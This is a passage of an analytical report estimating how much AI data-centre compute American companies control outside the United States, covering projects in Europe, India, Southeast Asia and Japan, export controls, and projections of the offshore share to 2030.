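Nscale has 30 megawatts in operation at Glomfjord, Norway, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. It isn't clear who rents the site.

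Nscale plans to sell shares in New York, and Nvidia will hold non-voting shares. Nscale's chips still will not count as American under the ownership test, because the company's headquarters will remain in London.

### France and Portugal

In France, the companies behind the largest projects are mostly French or Japanese. AI World singles out a SoftBank data center and a campus for Mistral, a French AI developer. Epoch AI lists a planned 1-gigawatt campus for Mistral, due in 2028, and three sites totaling 850 megawatts planned by Sesterce, a Marseille start-up. These four sites add up to less than a quarter of the 7.7 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for France, so most of that total depends on other projects or later expansions.

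Sesterce announced a building permit for a data center in Alixan, in south-eastern France, in July 2026, according to Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. The permit is an important step, but the site still counts only as announced.

These projects would add little to the American total under the ownership test, but they could add a lot under the use test if the owners rent out capacity as Nscale does. If American companies rented a third of the planned French capacity, they would control about 2.6 gigawatts there, more than all the AI capacity Europe has today by the Europe 2031 count. Mistral will presumably want its campus for its own models, but a property investor has less reason to prefer a European tenant.

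Portugal is also due to have a gigawatt-scale site by 2031. At Sines, Nscale so far plans to install 12,600 GB300 chips, which would draw about 20 megawatts. An American company will probably rent the chips, since Nscale's main customers are American.

### Compute under European control

European governments want more compute that American companies don't control. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from its newest models. According to AI World, this made Europe's dependence "painfully clear." European-owned chips would have let Europeans train or run other models, but would not have restored access to Anthropic's, because Anthropic would still have had the weights.

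Europe controls little AI compute so far. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists several public supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany and Isambard-AI in Britain, but notes that most of the largest private clusters are far bigger. Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 recent Nvidia chips in Munich, fewer than half as many as Nscale planned for Loughton. "Sovereign" data centers in Europe have 557 megawatts of active capacity, according to ABI Research's *Sovereign Cloud Data Center IT Capacity in Europe* (2026), but that figure covers all cloud computing, not just AI. ABI Research expects 3.09 gigawatts by 2035, about a seventh of the 21 gigawatts of AI sites that Europe 2031 expects by 2031.

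The largest public program is the EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The European Commission opened the bidding on July 30, 2026, offering €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract another €20 billion from private investors (*EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). The public money includes contributions from member states (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion had been committed when the bidding opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*).

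Even the full €30 billion (about $34 billion) may not be enough to build seven sites with room for about 100,000 chips each. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE, which has a similar capacity, costs $7.6 billion. Seven sites at that price would cost $53 billion. The EU could end up with fewer chips, fewer sites or a later completion date.

If the EU built all seven gigafactories with GB300s, each would need about 200 megawatts, for a total of 1.4 gigawatts. Suppose that without them, AI capacity in Europe would double from 2.5 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and American companies would still control 60%. Suppose also that once the gigafactories opened, some customers would leave American cloud companies, so those companies would build 0.4 gigawatts less in Europe.

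| Gigawatts in Europe | Now | 2030 without gigafactories | 2030 with gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-controlled | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Controlled by others | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Total | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| American part of the total | 60% | 60% | 43% |

The gigafactories raise Europe's total by 20% but lower the American-controlled amount by 13%. American-controlled compute in Europe still grows by more than two-thirds from today's level. If American companies controlled 100 gigawatts worldwide and installed the 0.4 gigawatts in the United States instead of Europe, their offshore share would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

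The result depends on who rents the gigafactories. If American AI developers leased half of the 1.4 gigawatts, they and the American cloud companies would control 3.3 gigawatts under the use test, more than without the program. This could happen if the private investors need reliable tenants to repay their loans. Narvik's backers called it Europe's first AI gigafactory, and Microsoft now rents much of it. Nscale said Stargate UK would focus on "sovereign workloads," although its purpose was to run an American company's models.

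The EU could prevent this by limiting who may use sites that receive public money. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set up a framework for assessing sovereignty. A strict version that covered owners, operators and tenants would reduce the American share more than one that only required data to stay in Europe.

Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which a more ambitious European policy triples Europe's share of world compute to 15% by 2031, partly by attracting more investment from American AI companies. It assumes that chip factories are already working near their limit, so most of the extra chips in Europe would otherwise have gone to the United States. Any of those chips that American companies installed in Europe instead of at home would raise their offshore share.

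### Announced, built and running capacity

The table uses the same definitions as the Gulf table. The last row is the site count plus an allowance of up to 1 gigawatt for unlisted chips in cloud regions. Its American figures are the rough estimates above. The row gives the same range for built and running capacity because the site count doesn't separate the two.

| Capacity in gigawatts | Announced | American part | Built | American part | Running | American part |
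|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik | 0.5 | About 0.2 | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Stargate UK (paused) | Up to 0.06 | Up to 0.06 | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Loughton | 0.05 | None since Microsoft left | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Nscale at Sines | 0.02 | Up to 0.02 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
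| France | 7.7 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Other listed sites | About 12.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| All of Europe | About 21 | Unknown | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |

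## Japan, India, Southeast Asia and the rest of the world

If about 15% of American-controlled compute is offshore, American companies have more compute in Asia, Canada, Latin America and other regions than in Europe and the Gulf combined. They would own nearly 5 million H100-equivalents abroad. Europe accounts for 1 million to 1.8 million and the Gulf for very little, which would leave more than 3 million. At the densities used for Europe, that much compute would need between 2.7 and 6 gigawatts.

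That is a lot of power to be missing from public lists, so the 15% offshore share may be too high. At 10%, the remainder would be 1.4 million to 2.2 million H100-equivalents and would need 1.2 to 3.3 gigawatts. But the gap is only weak evidence for a lower share, because outsiders can't tell how many AI chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft have in their cloud regions in Tokyo, Singapore, Mumbai, Sydney or Montreal.

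India has the largest documented American plans. Southeast Asia has many American-designed chips, but companies from other countries control a large part of them.

### India

India had 1.6 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in June 2026, according to the real estate company JLL, cited in Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). AI uses only a small part of this. Wood Mackenzie puts capacity dedicated to AI at 275 megawatts in 2025, according to *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026), enough for between 184,000 and 323,000 H100-equivalents. Even if American companies controlled every chip, India would have at most 7% of their compute abroad. The limit may be higher, because the 275-megawatt figure is a year old and may omit AI chips in ordinary cloud data centers.

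Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed $80.5 billion to data centers in India, according to the brokerage ICICI Securities, cited in *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026). Google's share is probably the $15 billion it plans to spend in Visakhapatnam, a port city on the southeast coast, which would leave $65.5 billion for Microsoft and Amazon. The total doesn't include Oracle or OpenAI.

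The number of megawatts that $80.5 billion will buy depends on what the money has to cover. Costs differ widely between two Japanese plans. The developer AirTrunk expects to spend $20 billion on 900 megawatts of IT capacity, according to Telecompaper's *AirTrunk plans USD 20 bln investment in new Japanese data centres*. The property company Mitsubishi Estate expects to spend less than half as much on 2.5 gigawatts, according to Telecompaper's *Mitsubishi Estate targets 2.5 GW of data centre capacity in Japan*. The table compares these plans with Google's project, JLL's forecast for India and the first phase of Stargate UAE.

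| Project or forecast | Cost | Capacity | Cost per megawatt | What $80.5 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi Estate, Japan | $9.3 billion | 2,500 MW | $3.7 million | 21.6 GW |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | 1,000 MW | $15 million | 5.4 GW |
| AirTrunk, Japan | $20 billion | 900 MW | $22 million | 3.6 GW |
| JLL's forecast for India, 2026–2029 | $110 billion | 4,400 MW | $25 million | 3.2 GW |
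| Stargate UAE, first phase | $7.6 billion | 200 MW | $38 million | 2.1 GW |

Mitsubishi Estate's budget almost certainly leaves out the servers, which tenants would pay for, while the Stargate UAE estimate includes the chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon normally buy their own chips, so the $80.5 billion probably buys 2 to 5 gigawatts, with the lower end more likely. Google's $15 billion looks low for a full gigawatt, since it would pay for only about 400 megawatts at the Stargate UAE price. Google may spend less because it designs its own chips, or it may need more money later.

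Google broke ground on its 1 GW AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, in April 2026. The hub will have three campuses, according to *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026) summarizes an August interview with Alexander Smith, who works on Google's infrastructure and energy supply in the Asia-Pacific region. Smith expected the first phase to take another 24 to 30 months and start operating by the end of 2028. Google aims to finish all the phases within five years, so part of the gigawatt may not be running until 2031.

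In October, crews were still clearing forest and farmland for what will be Google's largest data center outside the United States, according to The New Indian Express's *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). Local opponents have put up posters warning that people "cannot drink data." Smith said the site would use air cooling and need about as much water as an office of similar size. The protests could delay the largest block of clearly American compute planned in India.

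Control is much simpler at this site than at Stargate UAE. Google will presumably own the chips and run the data center, so the compute will count as American under both the ownership and operation tests. The site will also serve users outside India through undersea cables that Google is laying from Visakhapatnam to Singapore, Australia, the Middle East and Europe, with onward links to the United States.

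Most other Indian projects are at an early stage. In June 2026, developers had 0.32 gigawatts under construction, 2.92 gigawatts committed and 5.41 gigawatts in early development, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (2026). The amount under construction is less than a third of the gigawatt Google plans, so it can't include all of Google's project.

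JLL expects India to have 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2029. The ratings agency Crisil expects 7.5 gigawatts by March 2030, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). Wood Mackenzie expects 12 gigawatts by 2030, more than half of it for AI. Developers completed only 85 megawatts in the first half of 2026. To reach even JLL's figure by the end of 2029, they would have to build about seven times as fast as they did in that half.

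American companies can't avoid the wait by renting existing space, because only 2.8% of it is vacant. JLL expects hyperscalers to build 1.4 gigawatts for themselves by 2029, nearly 30% of new capacity. Even the low estimate of what $80.5 billion would buy is more than 1.4 gigawatts, so they will probably rent some buildings or finish part of the work after 2029. India's tax holiday for foreign cloud providers, which lasts until 2047, gives them a reason to keep expanding.

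### American chips under other companies' control

Companies built only 16% of Southeast Asia's data center capacity for their own use, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). The other 84% is colocation space, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. In the United States, 48% of running capacity is self-built.

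The 16% is not an estimate of the American share, because some of it may belong to Chinese companies that built for themselves, and an American cloud company can also put its own chips in a building it rents. The figure does show that the name on a building is often a poor guide to who controls the chips inside.

Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times. If Aolani used Nvidia chips in servers from Dell or Supermicro, all the main hardware suppliers would be American. But Aolani would own and operate the chips, and ByteDance would decide what to run on them, so none of this compute would be American under the ownership, operation or use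 test.

US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data center operators, but that would not put the tenants' servers under American control. A landlord can cut off the electricity, but it can't use its tenants' servers to train a model because it doesn't have the passwords. Richardson and colleagues used a broad definition of an operator that includes companies that only run the facility. Under that definition, a building full of ByteDance's servers could count as American.

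No public data show how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero estimates from known owners and tenants that 32% of running capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45% even without that assumption. The two largest operators, Bridge and DayOne, have 35% of the top ten operators' capacity and are linked to China mainly through ByteDance.

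These estimates leave 37% to 68% of capacity for everyone else, including local banks, telephone companies and governments as well as American cloud companies, so the American share could be well below a third. The estimates cover all data centers, and China's share of AI capacity may be larger because US export controls give Chinese companies a special reason to go abroad for AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia in 2025 on Nvidia H20 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

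Import figures have the same weakness. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is reportedly Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, which would be about 150,000 chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Counting these imports as American-controlled because the chips came from Nvidia could therefore be wrong.

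Nvidia's accounts are also an unreliable guide to where its chips are. The company recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but some of that came from sales to Taiwan and China.

Malaysia's official capacity figures are also easy to misread. In November 2026 a government minister said the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). All of Europe had 21.3 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2025, so Malaysia can hardly be running that much. The figure probably includes electricity that developers have reserved for later. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for power early to fix the price, even though they may have to pay a penalty if they don't use it.

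Investment approvals give a rough upper limit on new American projects in Malaysia. The United States was the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit (roughly $15 billion) in approved investments. If spent entirely on AI data centers, at $25 million to $38 million per megawatt, this would pay for 400 to 600 megawatts. The true figure is lower because the total includes other industries. Projects approved in earlier years would add capacity. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data center investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

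### Shipments and leases since the November rule

Within about a week of the new export rule, Nvidia stopped server shipments to four of the five countries on the US government's list. According to TechSpot, Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) names the same four countries but relies on an earlier press report. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) cites a separate source, an industry insider who called the suspension temporary. None of the accounts mentions a stoppage in Brazil, the fifth country.

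It isn't clear whether the stoppage affects American buyers. The rule exempts them from the country license requirement, so Nvidia could resume their deliveries first. Google can also install its own TPUs. But if American cloud companies can't get Nvidia servers in Malaysia for several months, they will probably install them elsewhere, most likely in the United States. In that case, the rule would at first lower the offshore share slightly.

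Cloud companies that already serve Chinese customers have until about mid-February 2027 to get a license. An executive at one of them told the Financial Times that "no one knows how to apply for this license." Until companies know how to apply, even one willing to comply can't tell its banks which customers it can keep.

Banks have already become more cautious. Some stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's project with ByteDance. Lenders also delayed a loan extension for a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients, according to Yicai Global. Borrowing matters more in Southeast Asia than in the United States, where hyperscalers fund much of their construction from profits. Southeast Asian data centers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) since 2023.

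On November 24 the US government put Megaspeed and six related firms on its trade blacklist. Malaysia then told data center operators not to host any of the seven, rent them space or provide services to them. Any chips they have in Malaysian data centers will therefore have to move, change hands or stay switched off.

Other projects depend on decisions that companies haven't made yet. Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok project in 2026. At $25 million to $38 million per megawatt, that would be 650 to 990 megawatts. ByteDance would need a license for the chips. The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa said up to half of the capacity operators have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen." That is one unnamed person's guess. Industry sources think data centers with a broader range of customers will suffer less. Many Chinese tenants in Malaysia use ordinary cloud computing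 for social media and online shopping, so not all of them will leave.

### Whether American companies will replace Chinese tenants

No American company appears to have announced taking over space or chips from a Chinese tenant because of the rule. It is too early to expect many such deals, since Chinese tenants can stay at least until the license deadline. Garcia Herrero lists American takeovers, canceled leases and chip rental prices among the signs to watch.

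If American companies leased every chip that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia on long exclusive terms, the American companies' offshore share would rise only from 15% to between 16% and 17%. The real increase would be smaller, because some of the chips may already have American owners and some Chinese tenants will get licenses. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese companies rent 23% of their computing power abroad in 2026, and about two-thirds of that is in Southeast Asia. If Chinese companies still own about 5% of the world's compute, or 8% with smuggled chips, they rent roughly 400,000 to 640,000 H100-equivalents in the region.

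Data center operators have good reason to look for American tenants. China-linked operators are the most exposed, because their main customers need licenses and the exemption for American companies doesn't cover the operators' own purchases. The private equity firms that own four of the ten largest operators are all considering selling them, and a long lease with Microsoft or Amazon would make a data center much easier to sell.

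American companies may be less interested in the landlords' buildings. A building in Johor is useful to them only if they want to serve customers nearby or can't get power sooner elsewhere. They would also have to fill it with chips they could have used at home, unless they rented the chips already there. Chinese tenants might stay and use Chinese chips, which don't need an American license if they contain no American technology. But Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75% below the H100, and China has too few factories to make many of them. Washington could also relax the rule, for example in talks with Beijing before their trade truce ends on January 10, 2027.

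An operator with an empty building could therefore get an American tenant, a Chinese tenant using Chinese chips, or no tenant at all, and only the American tenant would increase American-controlled compute.

### Japan

Japan has long built supercomputers but now plays only a marginal role in AI computing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. But the study counted only known clusters, so it probably missed AI chips in the cloud regions around Tokyo and Osaka.

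The two Japanese plans above would add 3.4 gigawatts. AirTrunk, which is based in Australia, plans campuses in Osaka and Greater Tokyo, as well as a group of data centers elsewhere in Japan with a local partner. Mitsubishi Estate wants at least ten facilities, ranging from several dozen to several hundred megawatts. Both companies are landlords, so the American-controlled share will depend on who rents the space. It isn't clear how much Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle or OpenAI will use.

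A few leases could make Japan an important location for American-controlled compute. If American cloud companies rented half of AirTrunk's 900 megawatts and installed chips with as much computing power per megawatt as those projected for Abu Dhabi, they would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents there, almost a fifth of what they probably own abroad today. Chinese companies compete for some of the same data center space, and Garcia Herrero reports that some of their deals in Japan are already under review. The November rule's limit on serving Chinese customers also applies in Japan.

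### South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Australia

Europe 2031 lists announced sites of 3 and 1 gigawatts in South Korea, 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts in Canada, and 1.5 and 1 gigawatts in Brazil, as well as plans for sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia. The list doesn't include owners or tenants, so none of this capacity can be counted as American yet. If an American company rented a tenth of the 3-gigawatt Korean site, it would have more capacity there than India had for AI in 2025.

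### Announced, built and running capacity

The table uses the same definitions as the Gulf and Europe tables. All the totals except Google's either cover every kind of data center or don't specify the kind. The row for other Indian sites assumes that Knight Frank's figures include Google's project. The American part of that row is a rough conversion of Microsoft's and Amazon's $65.5 billion.

| Capacity in gigawatts | Announced | American part | Built | American part | Running | American part |
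|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Visakhapatnam | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other data centers in India | About 9.3 | About 2 to 4 | About 1.6 | Unknown | About 1.6 | Unknown |
| Malaysia | Up to 23.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japan | At least 3.4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
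| South Korea | At least 4.0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada | At least 3.6 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brazil | At least 2.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

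## Projecting the share to 2030

American companies will probably control about ten times as many gigawatts of AI data centers abroad in 2030 as they did at the start of 2026. The share of their AI compute that is abroad will probably still be close to 15%. The tenfold growth comes from a forecast that may well be too high, but the share is less sensitive to that forecast because fast growth also adds chips in the United States.

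### The formula

For each region, the projection needs the region's share of the world's AI compute (s) and the fraction of the region's compute that American companies control (f).

abroad = s₁ × f₁ + s₂ × f₂ + …

offshore share = abroad ÷ (abroad + s_US × f_US)

The formula doesn't include the size of the world's stock. China's fraction is close to zero because of export controls, so Chinese growth changes the result only if it takes chips from the United States and from other countries in unequal proportions.

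Today the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, and countries other than China have 18%. The calculations below assume that American companies control 95% of the compute in the United States. That seems reasonable, since McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* projects that the hyperscalers alone will own or lease about 70% of the country's data center capacity. Using 90% or 98% instead would change the offshore share by less than one percentage point.

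The fraction that American companies control abroad is much less certain. If they control half of the 18 points, they have 9 points abroad and 68.4 at home, so their offshore share is about 12%. If they control four fifths, it is about 17%. The estimate of 12 points abroad corresponds to two thirds and gives 15%.

Treating Europe separately gives the same answer. Europe has about 5 points, and American companies probably control 60% of them, or 3 points. If they also control 70% of the other 13 points, or 9.1 points, the offshore share is 15%. This does not independently confirm the earlier estimate, because 70% is roughly what that estimate requires.

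### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031 starts from about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers worldwide at the beginning of 2026 and projects about 370 by 2031. It adapts a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, which projected 435 gigawatts by 2030. The newer forecast is lower mainly because of a bottleneck in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. In the newer forecast, annual growth slows from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031.

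Europe 2031 assumes that chipmakers will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. In theory, these could make enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onward. If half of that capacity went to AI, that would cover 390 to 430 gigawatts, so 370 gigawatts is possible. Shortages of memory or chip packaging could still limit production.

The regional shares for 2031 are about 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for all other countries, which leaves just under 70% for the United States. The European figure comes from a list of sites and assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced. The Chinese figure comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. Because the American share is the remainder, any error in the other three changes it.

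The 11% for other countries is the weakest of these figures. Europe 2031 cites announced gigawatt-scale sites in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which total almost 24 gigawatts, but 11% of 370 gigawatts is about 41. The other 17 would have to come from smaller sites or projects that nobody has announced yet. If these countries had only the 24 gigawatts and the remaining chips went to the United States, the offshore share in 2031 would be about 10%.

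If the world total grows 1.25-fold in the final year, it would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2030. Europe's share would still be falling from its 2028 peak of 8%, so the table uses an assumed share of 6%.

| | Start of 2026 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI capacity | 30 GW | 300 GW | 370 GW |
| In the United States | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| In Europe and elsewhere, except China | 18% | 17% | 16% |
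| Offshore share if American companies control half of the foreign part | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Offshore share if they control two thirds | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| Offshore share if they control four fifths | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| American-controlled capacity abroad, at two thirds | 3.6 GW | 34 GW | 39 GW |

In the first column, the 72% and 18% are shares of computing power, while the later figures are shares of gigawatts. The difference matters mostly for China, which drops out of the formula.

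The share might rise for a while before 2030. If Europe reached 8% in 2028 and the other foreign shares were already at their 2031 levels, the offshore share would be almost 17%.

To reach 34 gigawatts, American companies would have to add about 30 gigawatts abroad in five years. Their known plans in the Gulf, Europe and India add up to about 10, even if they fill the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Cloud companies often announce sites only two or three years before they open, so many of the sites for 2030 may not have been announced yet. But the gap is another reason to think the forecast may overestimate compute abroad.

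### How many gigawatts

Most other forecasts of the world total are far lower. *Sovereign AI*, a McKinsey presentation (Schaubroeck, 2026), gives scenarios of about 170, 220 and 300 gigawatts for data centers of all kinds in 2030. About 70% of the total would be for AI, so even the highest scenario has about 210 gigawatts of AI capacity. In the middle scenario, AI capacity grows 3.5-fold from 44 gigawatts in 2025, according to McKinsey's *Data center demands*.

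The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. At 70% load, 300 gigawatts of AI data centers would use about 1,840 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice the IEA's projection for all data centers.

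For these slower forecasts to be right, growth would have to drop sharply and soon. A 3.5-fold increase over five years is less than 1.3-fold a year, while chipmakers' quarterly sales of compute have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. The IEA's own satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. The 2030 figure will therefore probably fall between the two groups of forecasts.

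If American-controlled capacity abroad grew only three- to three-and-a-half-fold from 3.6 gigawatts, it would reach 11 to 13 gigawatts instead of 34. The offshore share would be the same in both cases if the slowdown affected every region equally. Either way, computing power would grow faster than capacity measured in gigawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt.

### The Federal Reserve's chart of planned clusters

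One set of figures seems to show the offshore share rising steeply. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), charts the existing and planned clusters on Epoch AI's list through 2030, excluding China. By the end of 2030, the United States has 54% of the total, the European Union 3% and the rest of the world 43% (Federal Reserve, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*).

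The table applies the formula to these figures, again assuming that American companies control two thirds of the compute abroad. Computing power is in quintillions (10^18) of 16-bit operations per second.

| Clusters included | United States | Abroad, except China | Offshore share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing in July 2025 | 1,401 | 282 | 12% |
| Existing and planned, end of 2027 | 15,682 | 2,703 | 11% |
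| Existing and planned, end of 2030 | 40,867 | 34,903 | 37% |
| End of 2030, without the Abu Dhabi campus | 40,867 | 14,903 | 20% |
| End of 2030, without the rumored Meta campus | 20,867 | 34,903 | 54% |
| End of 2030, without either | 20,867 | 14,903 | 33% |

The share falls slightly through 2027 and then more than triples, reaching 37% in 2030. Two entries on the list account for most of the growth in compute after 2027, the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a rumored Meta campus in the United States. Epoch AI very roughly estimates each at 20,000 in these units. The 2030 share would be 20% without the Abu Dhabi campus and 54% without the Meta campus, so the 37% figure is close to useless as a forecast.

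Even with both campuses excluded, the share is 33%, because the list contains few American projects for the last years of the decade. The American total doesn't change in 2028 or 2029, although American companies are unlikely to stop building for two years. The foreign total grows in those years mainly because of the 3-gigawatt proposal in South Korea and the second phase of Stargate UAE. Governments and new developers tend to announce large projects long before construction, while established American companies often don't publicize theirs.

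De Soyres and colleagues warn that the planned figures are not a forecast. They also note that the listed clusters make up only 10 to 20% of the world's existing computing capacity.

Their data on actual trade suggest the opposite. In the three customs categories they track, which cover servers, graphics cards and their parts, US imports were about twice as high in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, while the European Union's were only 25% higher. The American share of world imports rose from 32% to 39%. Some American buyers had brought purchases forward, and the categories include ordinary computer equipment, so the shift in AI chips may have been smaller.

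### Other forecasts by region

Forecasts for data centers of all kinds mostly show the United States growing faster than the rest of the world. These forecasts include ordinary servers and China, so they can't give the offshore share directly, but their growth rates can show which way it is likely to move. The table starts from an offshore share of 15% and assumes that American-controlled compute abroad grows as fast as all capacity outside the home region.

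| Forecast | Home region | Growth in the home region | Growth elsewhere | Resulting offshore share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Frank, 2025–2027 | North America | 1.65-fold | 1.44-fold | 13% |
| McKinsey, 2025–2030 | United States | 3.0-fold | 2.5-fold | 13% |
| JLL, 2025–2030 | The Americas | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 12% |

The Middle East is the fastest-growing region in Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026), at 62.5% a year. It adds 2 gigawatts between 2025 and 2027, while North America adds 21. A foreign region can therefore grow fastest for years without raising the offshore share.

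JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* may understate growth in American compute abroad. Its 12% annual growth rate for Asia and the Pacific includes a decline in companies' own server rooms as they move to the cloud. Colocation, the space that cloud companies rent, grows by 19% a year. Using that rate for the region would bring the offshore share in 2030 to about 14%.

Roland Berger forecasts that Europe's share of the world's data center capacity is likely to fall from 13% to around 10% by 2030, according to Data Centre Review's *Europe's share of global data centre capacity set to fall by 2030*.

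GlobalData, a market research firm, disagrees with the other forecasters about the United States. Its press release on Infomediu, *Global data center power consumption to rise threefold by 2030, forecasts GlobalData*, projects that China will overtake the United States and that China's share of world capacity will rise from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2030. If China's 8-point gain came entirely from the United States' share, the offshore share would rise from 15% to about 18%. But the forecast covers all data centers, not just those used for AI, and China can build data centers much faster than it can make advanced AI chips to fill them.

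### How many announced projects will open

Developers will not finish all the data centers they have announced. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 gigawatts of announced data centers worldwide and projects that companies will add just over 100 in the next five years. In March, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that only a third of the projects in the pipeline were under active development and that many of the rest would never open.

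Such a discount affects the offshore share only if it is larger in some countries than in others. The table shows the share in 2031 if developers complete only part of the capacity in the Europe 2031 forecast and American companies control two thirds of the foreign capacity.

| | All American capacity opens | Three quarters opens | Half opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign capacity opens | 14% | 18% | 25% |
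| Three quarters opens | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| Half opens | 8% | 10% | 14% |

The evidence on American completion rates is less bad than it looks. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, expected 30 to 50% of the 140 large data centers planned worldwide for 2026 to be late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Of the 16 gigawatts planned, only 5 were under construction, mostly in the United States. Developers may never build some of the planned centers, according to Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). Builders had started on 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts announced for 2027, according to Futurism.

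Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dispute this account. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks sites through satellite images and local filings. Over six months, the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that North American hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation. Two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction.

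According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, most delays and cancellations affect speculative projects that had no chance of opening in 2026. In Texas, for example, the grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, almost five times the state's record demand. They think 311 gigawatts of data center demand there is not real. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has an interest in calling rival estimates wrong, but other counts also suggest that Sightline's list is incomplete. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield found 25.3 gigawatts under construction in the Americas (Polifke 2026, *Global Data Center Market Comparison*).

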